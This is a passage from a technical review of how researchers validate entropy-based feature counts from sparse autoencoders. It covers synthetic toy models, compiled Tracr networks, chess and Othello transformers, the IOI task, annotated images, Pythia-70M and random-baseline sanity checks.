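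If the latents of a random SAE with matched L0 all had similar shares of the total activation, its F would be close to 4,096, more than twice the value for the oracle. Shuffling the decoder would not change F, because the formula uses only latent activations. Researchers would therefore need separate evidence that an SAE has recovered features before interpreting its F.

As a negative control, the experimenter could replace the synthetic activations with random noise that has the same covariance but no sparse features. Any count from an SAE trained on this noise would come from the SAE and the formula.

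The main test would still vary the number of features, but on several generators and with at least a few dozen models on each. The experimenter should report the correlation within each generator and at each L0, without the controls, so that a few extreme cases cannot produce a high value.

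## Trained networks whose features are partly known

Unlike toy models, which only copy their inputs, some small networks perform a real task that is simple enough that researchers know part of what the network has to represent. Whether they can use such a network to check a feature count depends on how complete that knowledge is.

### Networks built from programs

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It gives each value of a program variable, such as the digit at a position, its own dimension, so researchers know what every dimension stands for. Bereska and colleagues compiled two programs for sequences of up to five digits, one that reverses the sequence and one that sorts it.

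Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that compiled networks have no superposition. Bereska and colleagues tried to create superposition by compressing the M compiled dimensions into N neurons with a trained matrix W and reconstructing them as ReLU(WᵀWf), where f is the original activation vector. They trained the compressed network to match the original at every layer and in its output, then fitted SAEs with 100 latents to the final layer.

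The measured feature count, F, was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, both in compiled networks and in transformers trained from scratch. The compiled reversal network has 45 dimensions, so the ratio of features to dimensions, ψ = F/N, started at about 0.3. As the number of dimensions, N, shrank, ψ rose to about 1 and stayed there. Below the width where ψ reached 1, F fell along with N, and the network's performance declined and then collapsed.

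Bereska and colleagues hoped to validate F at several levels of superposition. Because ψ never rose above 1, they claim only "indirect evidence" that F measures a real limit on capacity. This evidence has some force, because the count of 12, taken from a wide layer, roughly predicts the width at which compression starts to damage the network. The SAE's 100 latents also leave room for an F far above N, so its settings did not predetermine the result.

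However, effective rank, which can't detect superposition, would probably also have stayed constant while the layer had spare dimensions and then fallen with N. An experiment in which ψ stays at or below 1 can't show that F is better than effective rank.

Applying the entropy formula directly to the compiled network's 45 labelled dimensions, without an SAE, would also give a reference value to compare with the count of 12. Bereska and colleagues do not report this value. They attribute the gap between 12 and 45 to redundancy in Tracr's output, which is plausible because the L1 penalty favours a single latent for dimensions that are always active together. Five digits and five positions make 10, so counts of 10 and 12 are not surprising, but nobody derived an expected count in advance.

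They attribute the lack of superposition to the tasks not being sparse. Reversing or sorting a sequence needs the same kinds of features on every input, so features that shared neurons would constantly interfere. They did not test this by varying the sparsity of the inputs, and I doubt this is the whole explanation. Only one digit can occupy a position, so if the five digits are equally common, each is absent from a given position 80 per cent of the time. At that sparsity, the small toy model already stores four features in two neurons.

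Features that never occur together are even easier to pack. Five digits fit into three neurons if two pairs each share a neuron, with the digits in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth digit has a neuron to itself. When one digit is present, the output for its opposite is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the outputs for the other three are 0. The compression formula therefore allows a ψ of 5/3 for the digits with no error. Either training did not find such an arrangement or the SAE did not detect it. Writing W by hand, with a known number of opposite pairs, would distinguish between these explanations and provide the controlled test that Bereska and colleagues wanted.

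Gupta and colleagues criticised Tracr for a different reason. Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, so a method that works on it may fail on a network that learned its weights. They therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. During training, they replaced one component's activations with those from another input, made the matching change in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also swapped the activations of components that had no role in the program and penalised any effect on the output. This produced 86 small transformers for which researchers know which components carry out each step.

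These networks proved useful for testing methods that search for circuits, the sets of components responsible for a behaviour. On 16 of them, the method ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons had found little difference. However, researchers know only which component, such as an attention head, computes a variable. They don't know which directions it uses or how many features they represent. Even the circuits may not be exact, because setting supposedly irrelevant components to zero affected some outputs.

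Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their tests because each network performs only one task and has too few features. They suggested training many circuits into one network, and a 2024 follow-up by Anders and Garriga-Alonso aimed to create polysemantic benchmarks with known circuits. The later *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has thousands of features but no network. Networks with 1, 5 or 20 built-in programs would still be a good test for F, because the true number of features, though unknown, should rise with the number of programs.

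### Agreement with another measure

When no list of features exists, researchers sometimes compare a feature count with another measure. Bereska and colleagues did this for a small network that learned to add two numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 10 gives 7. The network trained on 40 per cent of all pairs. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and only much later, in a sudden change called grokking, start to answer unseen pairs correctly.

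F dropped sharply when the network generalised. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network first stored answers using many superposed features, then switched to a compact method. They compared F with the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity based on how quickly the set of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. The weights of a simple solution can change in many ways with little effect on the loss, so its coefficient is low. Over 100 checkpoints saved during training, the two measures had a correlation of 0.908.

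Neither measure is a known number of features, so both could be wrong about it in the same way. They could also correlate because both fall during training. Suppose one quantity declines in a straight line over 100 checkpoints and another is flat except for a single drop at checkpoint 60. Their correlation is 0.85, even if they have nothing in common except the direction of change. The real curves had roughly these shapes. The learning coefficient decayed smoothly after an initial rise, while F fell abruptly.

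The reported significance (p < 0.001) is also unreliable, because all 100 checkpoints come from one training run. They are only 250 training steps apart, so consecutive values are similar. A common correction multiplies the sample size by (1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are each series' correlation with itself one checkpoint earlier. If both are 0.95, the 100 checkpoints are equivalent to about five independent observations, and the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.99 instead of from 0.87 to 0.94. Even this correction is too lenient, because it assumes that the series have no overall trend.

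More training runs would help most. If F dropped at the moment of generalisation in 20 networks that generalised at different times, the link between F and generalisation would be convincing. This result would be evidence that F detects a change, but not that its value before or after the change is correct.

### Lists that researchers draw up

Board games provide a long list of candidate features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied one transformer trained on chess games and another on Othello games. The networks receive only the moves as input, but predicting legal moves requires tracking the board. The list has 768 properties for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello.

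They trained more than 500 SAEs per game on a 512-dimensional layer and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves as a detector of each property, averaged over the list of properties. Reconstruction tests whether the board can be recovered from the latents together, using only those that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they indicate a given piece on a given square. The table gives the best scores alongside those of linear probes trained on the true boards.

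| Detectors | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Linear probes can recover almost the whole board from the layer's activations. The SAEs capture most of this information, but rarely with one latent per property. For example, a latent might respond to a common arrangement of several pieces.

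The chess coverage score is much better evidence of feature recovery than the Othello score, because a detector that fires on every board would score much lower in chess. Such a detector has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q) for a property present on a fraction q of boards. In Othello, each colour occupies about 27 per cent of the squares on average over a whole game, so the detector would score about 0.4. In chess it would score at most 0.08, because no more than 32 of the 768 properties can be true at once.

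Probes cannot establish that these properties are the network's own features. A probe could probably also detect "a white piece on f3", which would lengthen the list of properties without changing the network. How the properties are described also matters. The SAE latents mostly tracked the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, as in "my knight" instead of "the white knight", so Karvonen and colleagues used only positions with White to move. If they had mixed both players' turns, a perfect latent for "my knight on this square" could have scored an F1 of only about 0.5 as a detector of white knights.

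The researchers acknowledge that their list reflects preconceptions and may leave out important features. It also leaves out many of the latents they found, such as those that respond to particular characters in the game record. The figure of 768 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of features. Two of the researchers, Karvonen and Rager, later co-led *SAEBench*. Researchers still use board games. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) covers detecting rule violations in an Othello network.

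Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features, because a layer can contain information that the network doesn't use. A stronger claim requires changing the feature and observing the effect on behaviour. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for a language task in GPT-2 small. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier work had traced how the model performs this task and found three relevant attributes: the name that appears once, the name that is repeated, and which of them comes first.

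They built a dictionary from these attributes without training an SAE. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus one direction per attribute. The model still performed the task well with these approximations. Replacing John's direction with Mary's usually changed the output the same way as changing the name in the prompt did. The list of attributes is therefore close to complete for this task, but nobody has shown the same for the board games.

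Conclusions about SAEs changed as the designs improved. In the first version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that L1 SAEs, the kind from which Bereska and colleagues compute F, gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, gated SAEs did better, and TopK SAEs did better still in most cases. The 2025 version of the paper concludes that both are competitive with the supervised dictionary if they are trained on prompts from the task. L1 SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task.

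Even a nearly complete list of attributes does not determine the number of features. Makelov and colleagues note that an SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of the three attributes, so that each prompt activates only one. There would then be roughly 220 names in each role, so the supervised dictionary would have about 440 directions for names and two for their order. Both dictionaries contain the same information, but if the three attributes contribute equally to the total activation and all values are equally common, F is about 140 for the supervised dictionary and 100,000 for the SAE.

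The supervised dictionary clearly shows what an SAE has missed. At one location in the model, the repeated name and the name that appears once affect the answer about equally. With the best penalty, L1 autoencoders had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 81 to 85 per cent of the names that appear once, but for only 5 to 10 per cent of the repeated names. Increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 latents made little difference. The missed directions were slightly shorter than the others, and when Makelov and colleagues weakened the longer ones, the SAEs found more of the missed names.

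At the same location, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious shared meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this splitting in a toy model whose activations form two clusters. For any L1 coefficient, an SAE with enough randomly placed latents had a lower loss than the ideal SAE with two latents, even with unlimited data. A stronger penalty therefore may not stop splitting, which is another reason not to treat a plateau in F as proof of a correct count. A total could even be right by accident, if the names an SAE misses offset the extra latents from splitting.

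### Annotated and edited images

For images, people can supply the list of known features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they looked for up to three latents that together fire on the images with that attribute, adding each latent to cover images the others miss. They then subtracted an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches.

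A latent that appears to detect striped bellies might instead detect something that tends to occur with them, such as the forests where striped birds live. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, and removed failed edits by hand. Their score is the change in how often the latents for the added attribute fire, minus the change for the removed attribute. If an edit replaces "solid" with "striped", and the "striped" latents go from firing on 10 to 60 per cent of images while the "solid" latents drop from 70 to 40 per cent, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

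Both scores clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, which several existing measures failed to do. Groups of latents matched attributes better than single latents did, but every SAE scored well below a linear probe. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply, so agreement with labels can improve while the latents get worse.

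Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. The best size depends on the type of SAE, so it is not a reliable estimate of the number of features. On the same CLIP outputs and bird labels, matching peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, and it was still rising at 4,096 for JumpReLU. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are also a limitation, because a latent for a real feature that nobody annotated is not counted as a match.

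### From a partial list to a total

Researchers who know only some of a network's features can estimate the total in the same way that ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Ecologists mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. They then divide the size of that sample by the fraction of the marked animals that were caught again. Suppose researchers know 100 features of a network, an SAE recovers 80 of them, and 1,000 of its latents each match a different real feature. If the SAE finds unlisted features equally often, the estimate is 1,000/0.8, or 1,250 features.

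But people tend to list properties that are common and easy to tell apart, so a list of features is not a random sample. The listed features are probably also the easiest for an SAE to find. Klotz and colleagues had higher matching scores for everyday objects than for the finer attributes of birds, and they explain the difference in a similar way. If the SAE in the example recovered only 20 per cent of the unlisted features, its 920 other matches would imply 4,600 unlisted features and a total of 4,700. In both cases the researchers would know that the SAE had missed 20 features on their list, but they could not tell from the list whether the total was 1,250 or 4,700.

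## Where synthetic validation fails to carry over to real networks

Researchers lack even a partial list of features for most of what a language model represents, so anyone who computes a feature count for such a model has to assume that the measure works as it did on toy models. For the entropy count, that assumption includes several steps that nobody has tested.

### The count for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues computed F in all six layers of Pythia-70M, using public SAEs with 32,768 latents for 512-dimensional activations. In each layer they measured the residual stream and the outputs of attention, which moves information between words, and the MLP, which processes each word separately. The MLP outputs had the highest counts and the attention outputs the lowest. Counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Earlier studies of intrinsic dimension,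 the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation on the surface where a layer's activations lie, also found an early-to-middle peak. With only six layers to compare, this agreement is weak support for F.

The MLP in layer 1 has the highest feature count, but the paper gives this count as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in the plot's caption. Both describe it as 20 times the number of neurons. The layer has 512 neurons, so the caption's figure is 19.5 times that number and the text's is 10.9 times, and only the caption's figure fits the description. The 5,600 may be a mistake, or it may come from a different run or layer.

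The paper's convergence test varied only the amount of text. F levelled off after about 20,000 samples, but Bereska and colleagues list the same number of texts for the analysis, so the curve may not extend far beyond that point. Even a flat curve would rule out only the error from using too little text. It would not show how F depends on the SAE, because the public SAEs came with a fixed λ and dictionary size, and the three random seeds only shuffled the texts.

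These SAEs also fall outside the range of the toy test, with 64 latents per neuron. The toy test went up to only 32, where feature splitting was already lowering the correlation. If the Pythia layer represents 5,000 features, its SAE has more than enough latents and can split them, but if the layer represents 100,000, the SAE has too few to give most features their own latent. F would be wrong in both cases.

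An untrained network would be a useful control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs produce apparent features even from transformers with random weights. If F also peaked in the early MLPs of an untrained Pythia-70M, the peak in the trained model would not be evidence of anything it had learned.

### Counts after adversarial training

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an attacker can exploit the interference between features. If so, training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, including networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 512 neurons and ResNet-18, a standard deep network. They trained each network against attacks of different strengths ε, fitted a line to F as a function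 of ε, and divided the line's slope by the F of the normally trained network.

The direction of the effect varied with the number of classes. F usually rose in tasks with two classes, at most to about double, and fell by up to 60 per cent in tasks with ten. Each step up Bereska and colleagues' four-step scale of task complexity lowered the normalised slope by 0.745, which at ε = 0.3 amounts to 22 per cent of the original F. They attribute this, and the opposite effects in wide and narrow networks, to differences in spare capacity. In their explanation, networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while networks without it prune features.

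The experiments used λ = 0.1 and four latents per neuron throughout, but this does not make narrow and wide layers comparable. If neurons have activations of similar size, a 512-neuron layer's activation vector is eight times as long as an 8-neuron layer's. Unless the wide layer also has many more features active at once, each feature activates more strongly there, so the same λ suppresses it less.

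This could make F respond differently to the same change in activation scale. In the earlier example with 20 features, halving the activations lowers F by 11 per cent at λ = 0.1 but by about 26 per cent at λ = 0.2. If adversarial training shrank activations equally in all networks, the narrow ones would appear to lose more features. A change in scale would explain why F rises in wide networks only if their activations grew.

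The largest increases in F, up to fourfold, were in the deep layers of ResNet-18. With the limit of four latents per neuron, F can't exceed 4N, so the layers with fourfold growth must have started with an F of at most N. By Bereska and colleagues' definition, these layers had no superposition before adversarial training. Their growth may well be real, but much of it could be the layers filling unused dimensions.

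F may also fall because a network learned less, rather than because it pruned features. An 8-neuron network, for example, may fail to learn a ten-class task under attack. Comparing networks of similar accuracy would separate the two explanations.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the smallest p-values suggest. The regressions pool measurements that are not independent, since they come from the same trained networks on normal and attacked images. The trend for ResNet-18 is based on four widths. Among the simpler networks, Bereska and colleagues report stronger results for convolutional ones (p < 0.02) than for fully connected ones (p ≈ 0.09), and say they don't know why. They also have no explanation for why moderate attacks raised F on the three-class tasks while strong ones lowered it.

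Adversarial training probably does change the SAEs' activations differently on easy and hard tasks, because the contrast between the two is large. To test whether F measures the number of features, an experimenter could train toy models with 8 to 512 neurons, change the number of features they represent by known amounts, and fit SAEs with the same λ and the same four latents per neuron. The comparison would be much more convincing if F changed in proportion to the number of features at every width.

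### An SAE compared with partly random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides the most direct evidence that synthetic and real tests can disagree, since it includes both. Its synthetic test placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 were active on each input, with strengths that varied around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

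In one version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8, which is surprisingly far below TopK's result given how similar the two designs are. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation.

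In the other version, the most common feature was up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

In these percentages, a feature present on 6 per cent of inputs counts the same as one present on 3 in a million. Based on the published distribution, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. The entropy count, F, has the opposite bias, giving rare features little weight. On this data, F would be about 880 for a perfect SAE and about 815 for an SAE with perfect latents for only the most common 43 per cent of features, so missing more than 1,800 features would lower the count by only 7 per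 cent.

The second part of the study used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true features are unknown. It compared ordinary SAEs, trained on 500 million tokens, with three restricted versions. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, so only the encoder learns. The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so only the decoder and the firing thresholds learn. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

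The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random starts. The frozen versions use the starting distribution that the researchers chose for their main results.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
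| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on both sparse probing and RAVEL, the test of editing one fact without changing others. The abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the scores it cites come from different baselines: 0.69 for sparse probing from the frozen decoder, and 0.73 for RAVEL from the soft-frozen one. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Training clearly helps, but by less than most people would expect if it turned random directions into real features.

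The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and sparse probing depends only on that. A soft-frozen direction can also learn quite a lot, since a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The researchers correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment.

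The stricter test partly answers the objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the largest possible alignment with a perpendicular feature is 0.31, but the RAVEL score was still 0.68 and the single-latent probing score was 0.64. The frozen encoder is the hardest baseline to dismiss, because its latents respond to random projections of the activations, yet about 30 per cent of them had an automated interpretability score above 0.7.

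TopK did well on synthetic data but had no clear advantage on Gemma, where partly frozen TopK SAEs again scored close to the fully trained one. The researchers conclude that its better recovery on synthetic data was an artefact of the set-up, but the evidence does not establish this. Their main claim is that these scores can't distinguish learned features from random ones. If that is true, the scores also can't show that TopK failed to recover Gemma's features.

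Shi and colleagues read the study more narrowly. They think near-parity limits what a high score can prove about an SAE but leaves open how the language model represents its features. They also point out that RAVEL hardly distinguishes anything at some sites. Every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 in the later Gemma layer and in Llama. The researchers who ran the study describe their results as a critique of evaluation and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design.

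### More features than latents

The synthetic test in that study gave the SAE the correct number of latents, but the evidence suggests that current dictionaries for language models are too small. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the part of an activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activation, then split the error into the part the map could predict and the part it could not.

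In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues think the predictable part contains features that the smaller SAEs have not learned, and extrapolating their curves suggests that some would remain unlearned even at very large sizes. The unpredictable part stayed almost constant. An SAE trained only on the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

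An SAE's count could be too low because it misses features, while some of its latents may be fitting activity that no sparse feature produces. The toy models contain no such activity, but adding dense noise to their activations would show how much of that noise is counted in F.

### Features that curve

The synthetic tests also assume that each feature is a single direction, but language models can represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. Shi and colleagues review experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in which replacing only the circular part of an activation reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, so the models appear to use the information in that part.

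It isn't clear how many features such a circle should add to a count. A researcher could count it as one circular feature or as two coordinates. In another study in the review, compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, produced a similar circle, so the right count for the months might be twelve.

The feature count from an SAE depends on how its latents cover the circle. Latents can only add positive amounts of their directions, so covering a plane takes at least three. An SAE could also use seven, one for each day. If the latents had equal shares of activation, the circle would add 3 to the feature count in the first case and 7 in the second. Shi and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruction of such curved structures kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions. A larger dictionary could therefore raise F without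 finding anything the smaller one had missed.

### Random sums and real activations

Even if every feature were a direction, the directions in a trained network might be arranged differently from random ones. Engels and colleagues found evidence of this when they checked their method for splitting SAE errors.

The first test used artificial activations built from the latents of a Gemma SAE, keeping the latents' real directions and patterns of activity. This made it possible to hide some latents, add known amounts of noise, and check whether the method detected the noise. Its estimates of two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

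The next test used sums of random vectors, with about 100 active at once out of 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. Leaving out some of the vectors imitated an incomplete SAE. With no noise, the variance explained by the incomplete sum plus the linear prediction should have stayed flat as more vectors were left out, but it dipped in the middle and formed a parabola.

A short calculation accounts for the shape. Suppose the missing vectors provide a fraction a of the variance, and the missing and remaining parts are independent and spread equally over all dimensions. A linear map can't tell the two parts apart, so its best guess for the missing part is a times the whole activation. The variance it leaves unexplained is:

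(1 − a)²a + a²(1 − a) = a(1 − a)

This is zero when none or all of the variance is missing and reaches 25 per cent when half is missing. The method did not show this dip for the latents of the Gemma SAE. Engels and colleagues propose that the features an SAE has not yet learned lie largely in a different part of the space from those it has, a separation that random directions lack.

Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) compared how GPT-2 responds to disturbances of real and artificial activations. To reproduce the response seen with real activations, the artificial ones had to match both the sparsity of the sparse autoencoder latents and the cosines between them.

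This is a problem for synthetic benchmarks with nearly random feature directions, including *SynthSAEBench*. If common and rare features occupy partly separate dimensions in a real model, the common ones may suffer less interference than they do in these benchmarks. The evidence is indirect, however, because the realistic vectors in the Gemma experiment were made from SAE latents. They resemble real activations only as far as the SAE captured the model's features.

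One of the other results favours the standard synthetic model. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map predicts the squared length of real activations almost perfectly. The model implies this if features are perpendicular and feature i always has strength sᵢ when present. Adding up all the feature directions, each multiplied by its sᵢ, then gives a vector whose dot product with any activation equals that activation's squared length. But the same result could occur if an activation's length depended mainly on one dominant direction, so it can't confirm that the rest of the activation is a sum of sparse features.

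### Dictionaries that change between runs

If an SAE had found a network's true features, another SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

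| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. Most other benchmark scores did not improve steadily with more data. At 50 million tokens, over two thirds of the BatchTopK latents still had no close match. The shorter runs may have needed more training, so these figures do not measure how much two full-length runs would differ.

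SAEs from independent runs might agree less than these did. For 67 per cent of the latents in the smallest BatchTopK run, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that these latents have recognisable counterparts. But in two of their three example pairs, from L1 SAEs, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to be chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights, which may explain some of the agreement.

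Studies that train SAEs from different random starts give mixed results. Shi and colleagues describe two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, where 94 per cent of the latents in one matched a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Other researchers they cite found that many latents did not reappear in other runs. Those latents carried little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. Although they changed individually between runs, together they occupied similar subspaces.

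F depends only on the latents' shares of activation, so it could stay the same through all of this. Stable values of F across random starts would therefore be weak evidence that the SAEs found the same features. Even that check is missing for Pythia-70M, because Bereska and colleagues used only one SAE at each location.

### When a synthetic result transfers

Despite these differences, SAEs behave in some of the same ways on synthetic data and in language models. In both, they learn common features before rare ones. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, they recovered almost only the common features. Engels and colleagues cite work on a Claude model in which the frequency of chemical elements, cities and foods predicted whether an SAE had a latent for them. In both settings, SAEs also achieve good reconstruction before they learn reliable features, as the results of Plascencia and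 of Ghosh and colleagues illustrate. *SynthSAEBench* uses trees of features to produce another effect, first found in language models, in which a more specific latent takes over a general feature.

Such parallels make synthetic data reasonable for studying why an SAE goes wrong, but they give less reason to trust an estimated feature count. An SAE may learn common features first whether a layer represents 10,000 features or a million, so seeing this behavior in both synthetic and real models is weak evidence that the count is right.

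When a synthetic test is easier than the real problem, a failure can tell researchers much more than a success. Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50 per cent chance of working on language models. Suppose also that methods that work there pass the synthetic test 95 per cent of the time, and methods that don't still pass 60 per cent of the time. Passing would raise the method's chance of working only to 61 per cent, but failing would lower it to 11 per cent.

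When a synthetic test is harder than the real problem, a pass can be stronger evidence than a failure. If a method starts with a 50 per cent chance of working on real networks, and working methods pass the test 60 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, a pass raises that chance to 75 per cent and a failure lowers it only to 33 per cent.

The synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* may be harder than a more realistic one. The researchers argue that more realism would only add difficulty, because their features are independent and the SAE's settings match the truth. But 20 active features in 100 dimensions is very dense. With random directions, interference adds an error of about 45 per cent of a feature's strength to each reading, compared with 21 per cent in *SynthSAEBench*. Even along the true directions, several dozen absent features would read above 1, the typical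 strength of a feature that is present. TopK still learned the directions when all features were equally common, so density alone doesn't explain why the other three failed.

When the researchers ran the same four kinds of SAE on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK again did best. At k = 20, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, had found Matryoshka SAEs best at recovery on that benchmark. The two comparisons used different scores and probably different dictionary sizes, since variance explained is higher in the newer one. If the ranking of SAE designs can reverse on the same artificial data, a ranking from one synthetic test is a poor basis for choosing a design for a language model.

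A failure on a synthetic model can also refute a general rule, and then it hardly matters how realistic the model is. In some synthetic tests, reconstruction was good but recovery of the true features was poor. Anyone who infers recovery from reconstruction in a language model therefore needs a reason why that model is different.

### Packing degree in a trained layer

Shi and colleagues' packing degree is the number of overlapping features per neuron that one decoder can read with an R² of at least 1 − ε for each feature. It avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on how an SAE divides up the activations.

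In the earlier example of two features that push one neuron in opposite directions, both qualify with a ReLU decoder if each is present with a probability of at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.05, this limit is about 4.8 per cent, so the packing degree is 2 if each feature occurs on 4 per cent of inputs and 0 if each occurs on 6 per cent. With a linear decoder, it is 0 at any frequency. A reported packing degree therefore means little without the tolerance, the type of decoder and the distribution of inputs.

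A toy model provides everything else the definition requires. For a trained network, Shi and colleagues say that researchers must first hypothesize which properties of the input the activations represent, then estimate each property's direction. Calculating R² also requires the true values of those properties. Even then, a high packing degree would not show that the network uses the features, and a later layer may use a feature that no decoder can read within the chosen tolerance.

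The chess-playing transformer comes close to meeting these requirements. Its list has 768 board properties for a layer with 512 dimensions, and linear probes detect them with an average F1 of 0.98. For a rare property, that corresponds to an R² of about 0.96. If every property reached that level and overlapped at least one other, the packing degree would be at least 768/512, or 1.5, at a tolerance of 0.05. But this figure depends on which properties are listed. A probe could probably also detect whether each square holds a white piece of any kind, or a black one, and adding these 128 properties would raise the figure to 1.75.
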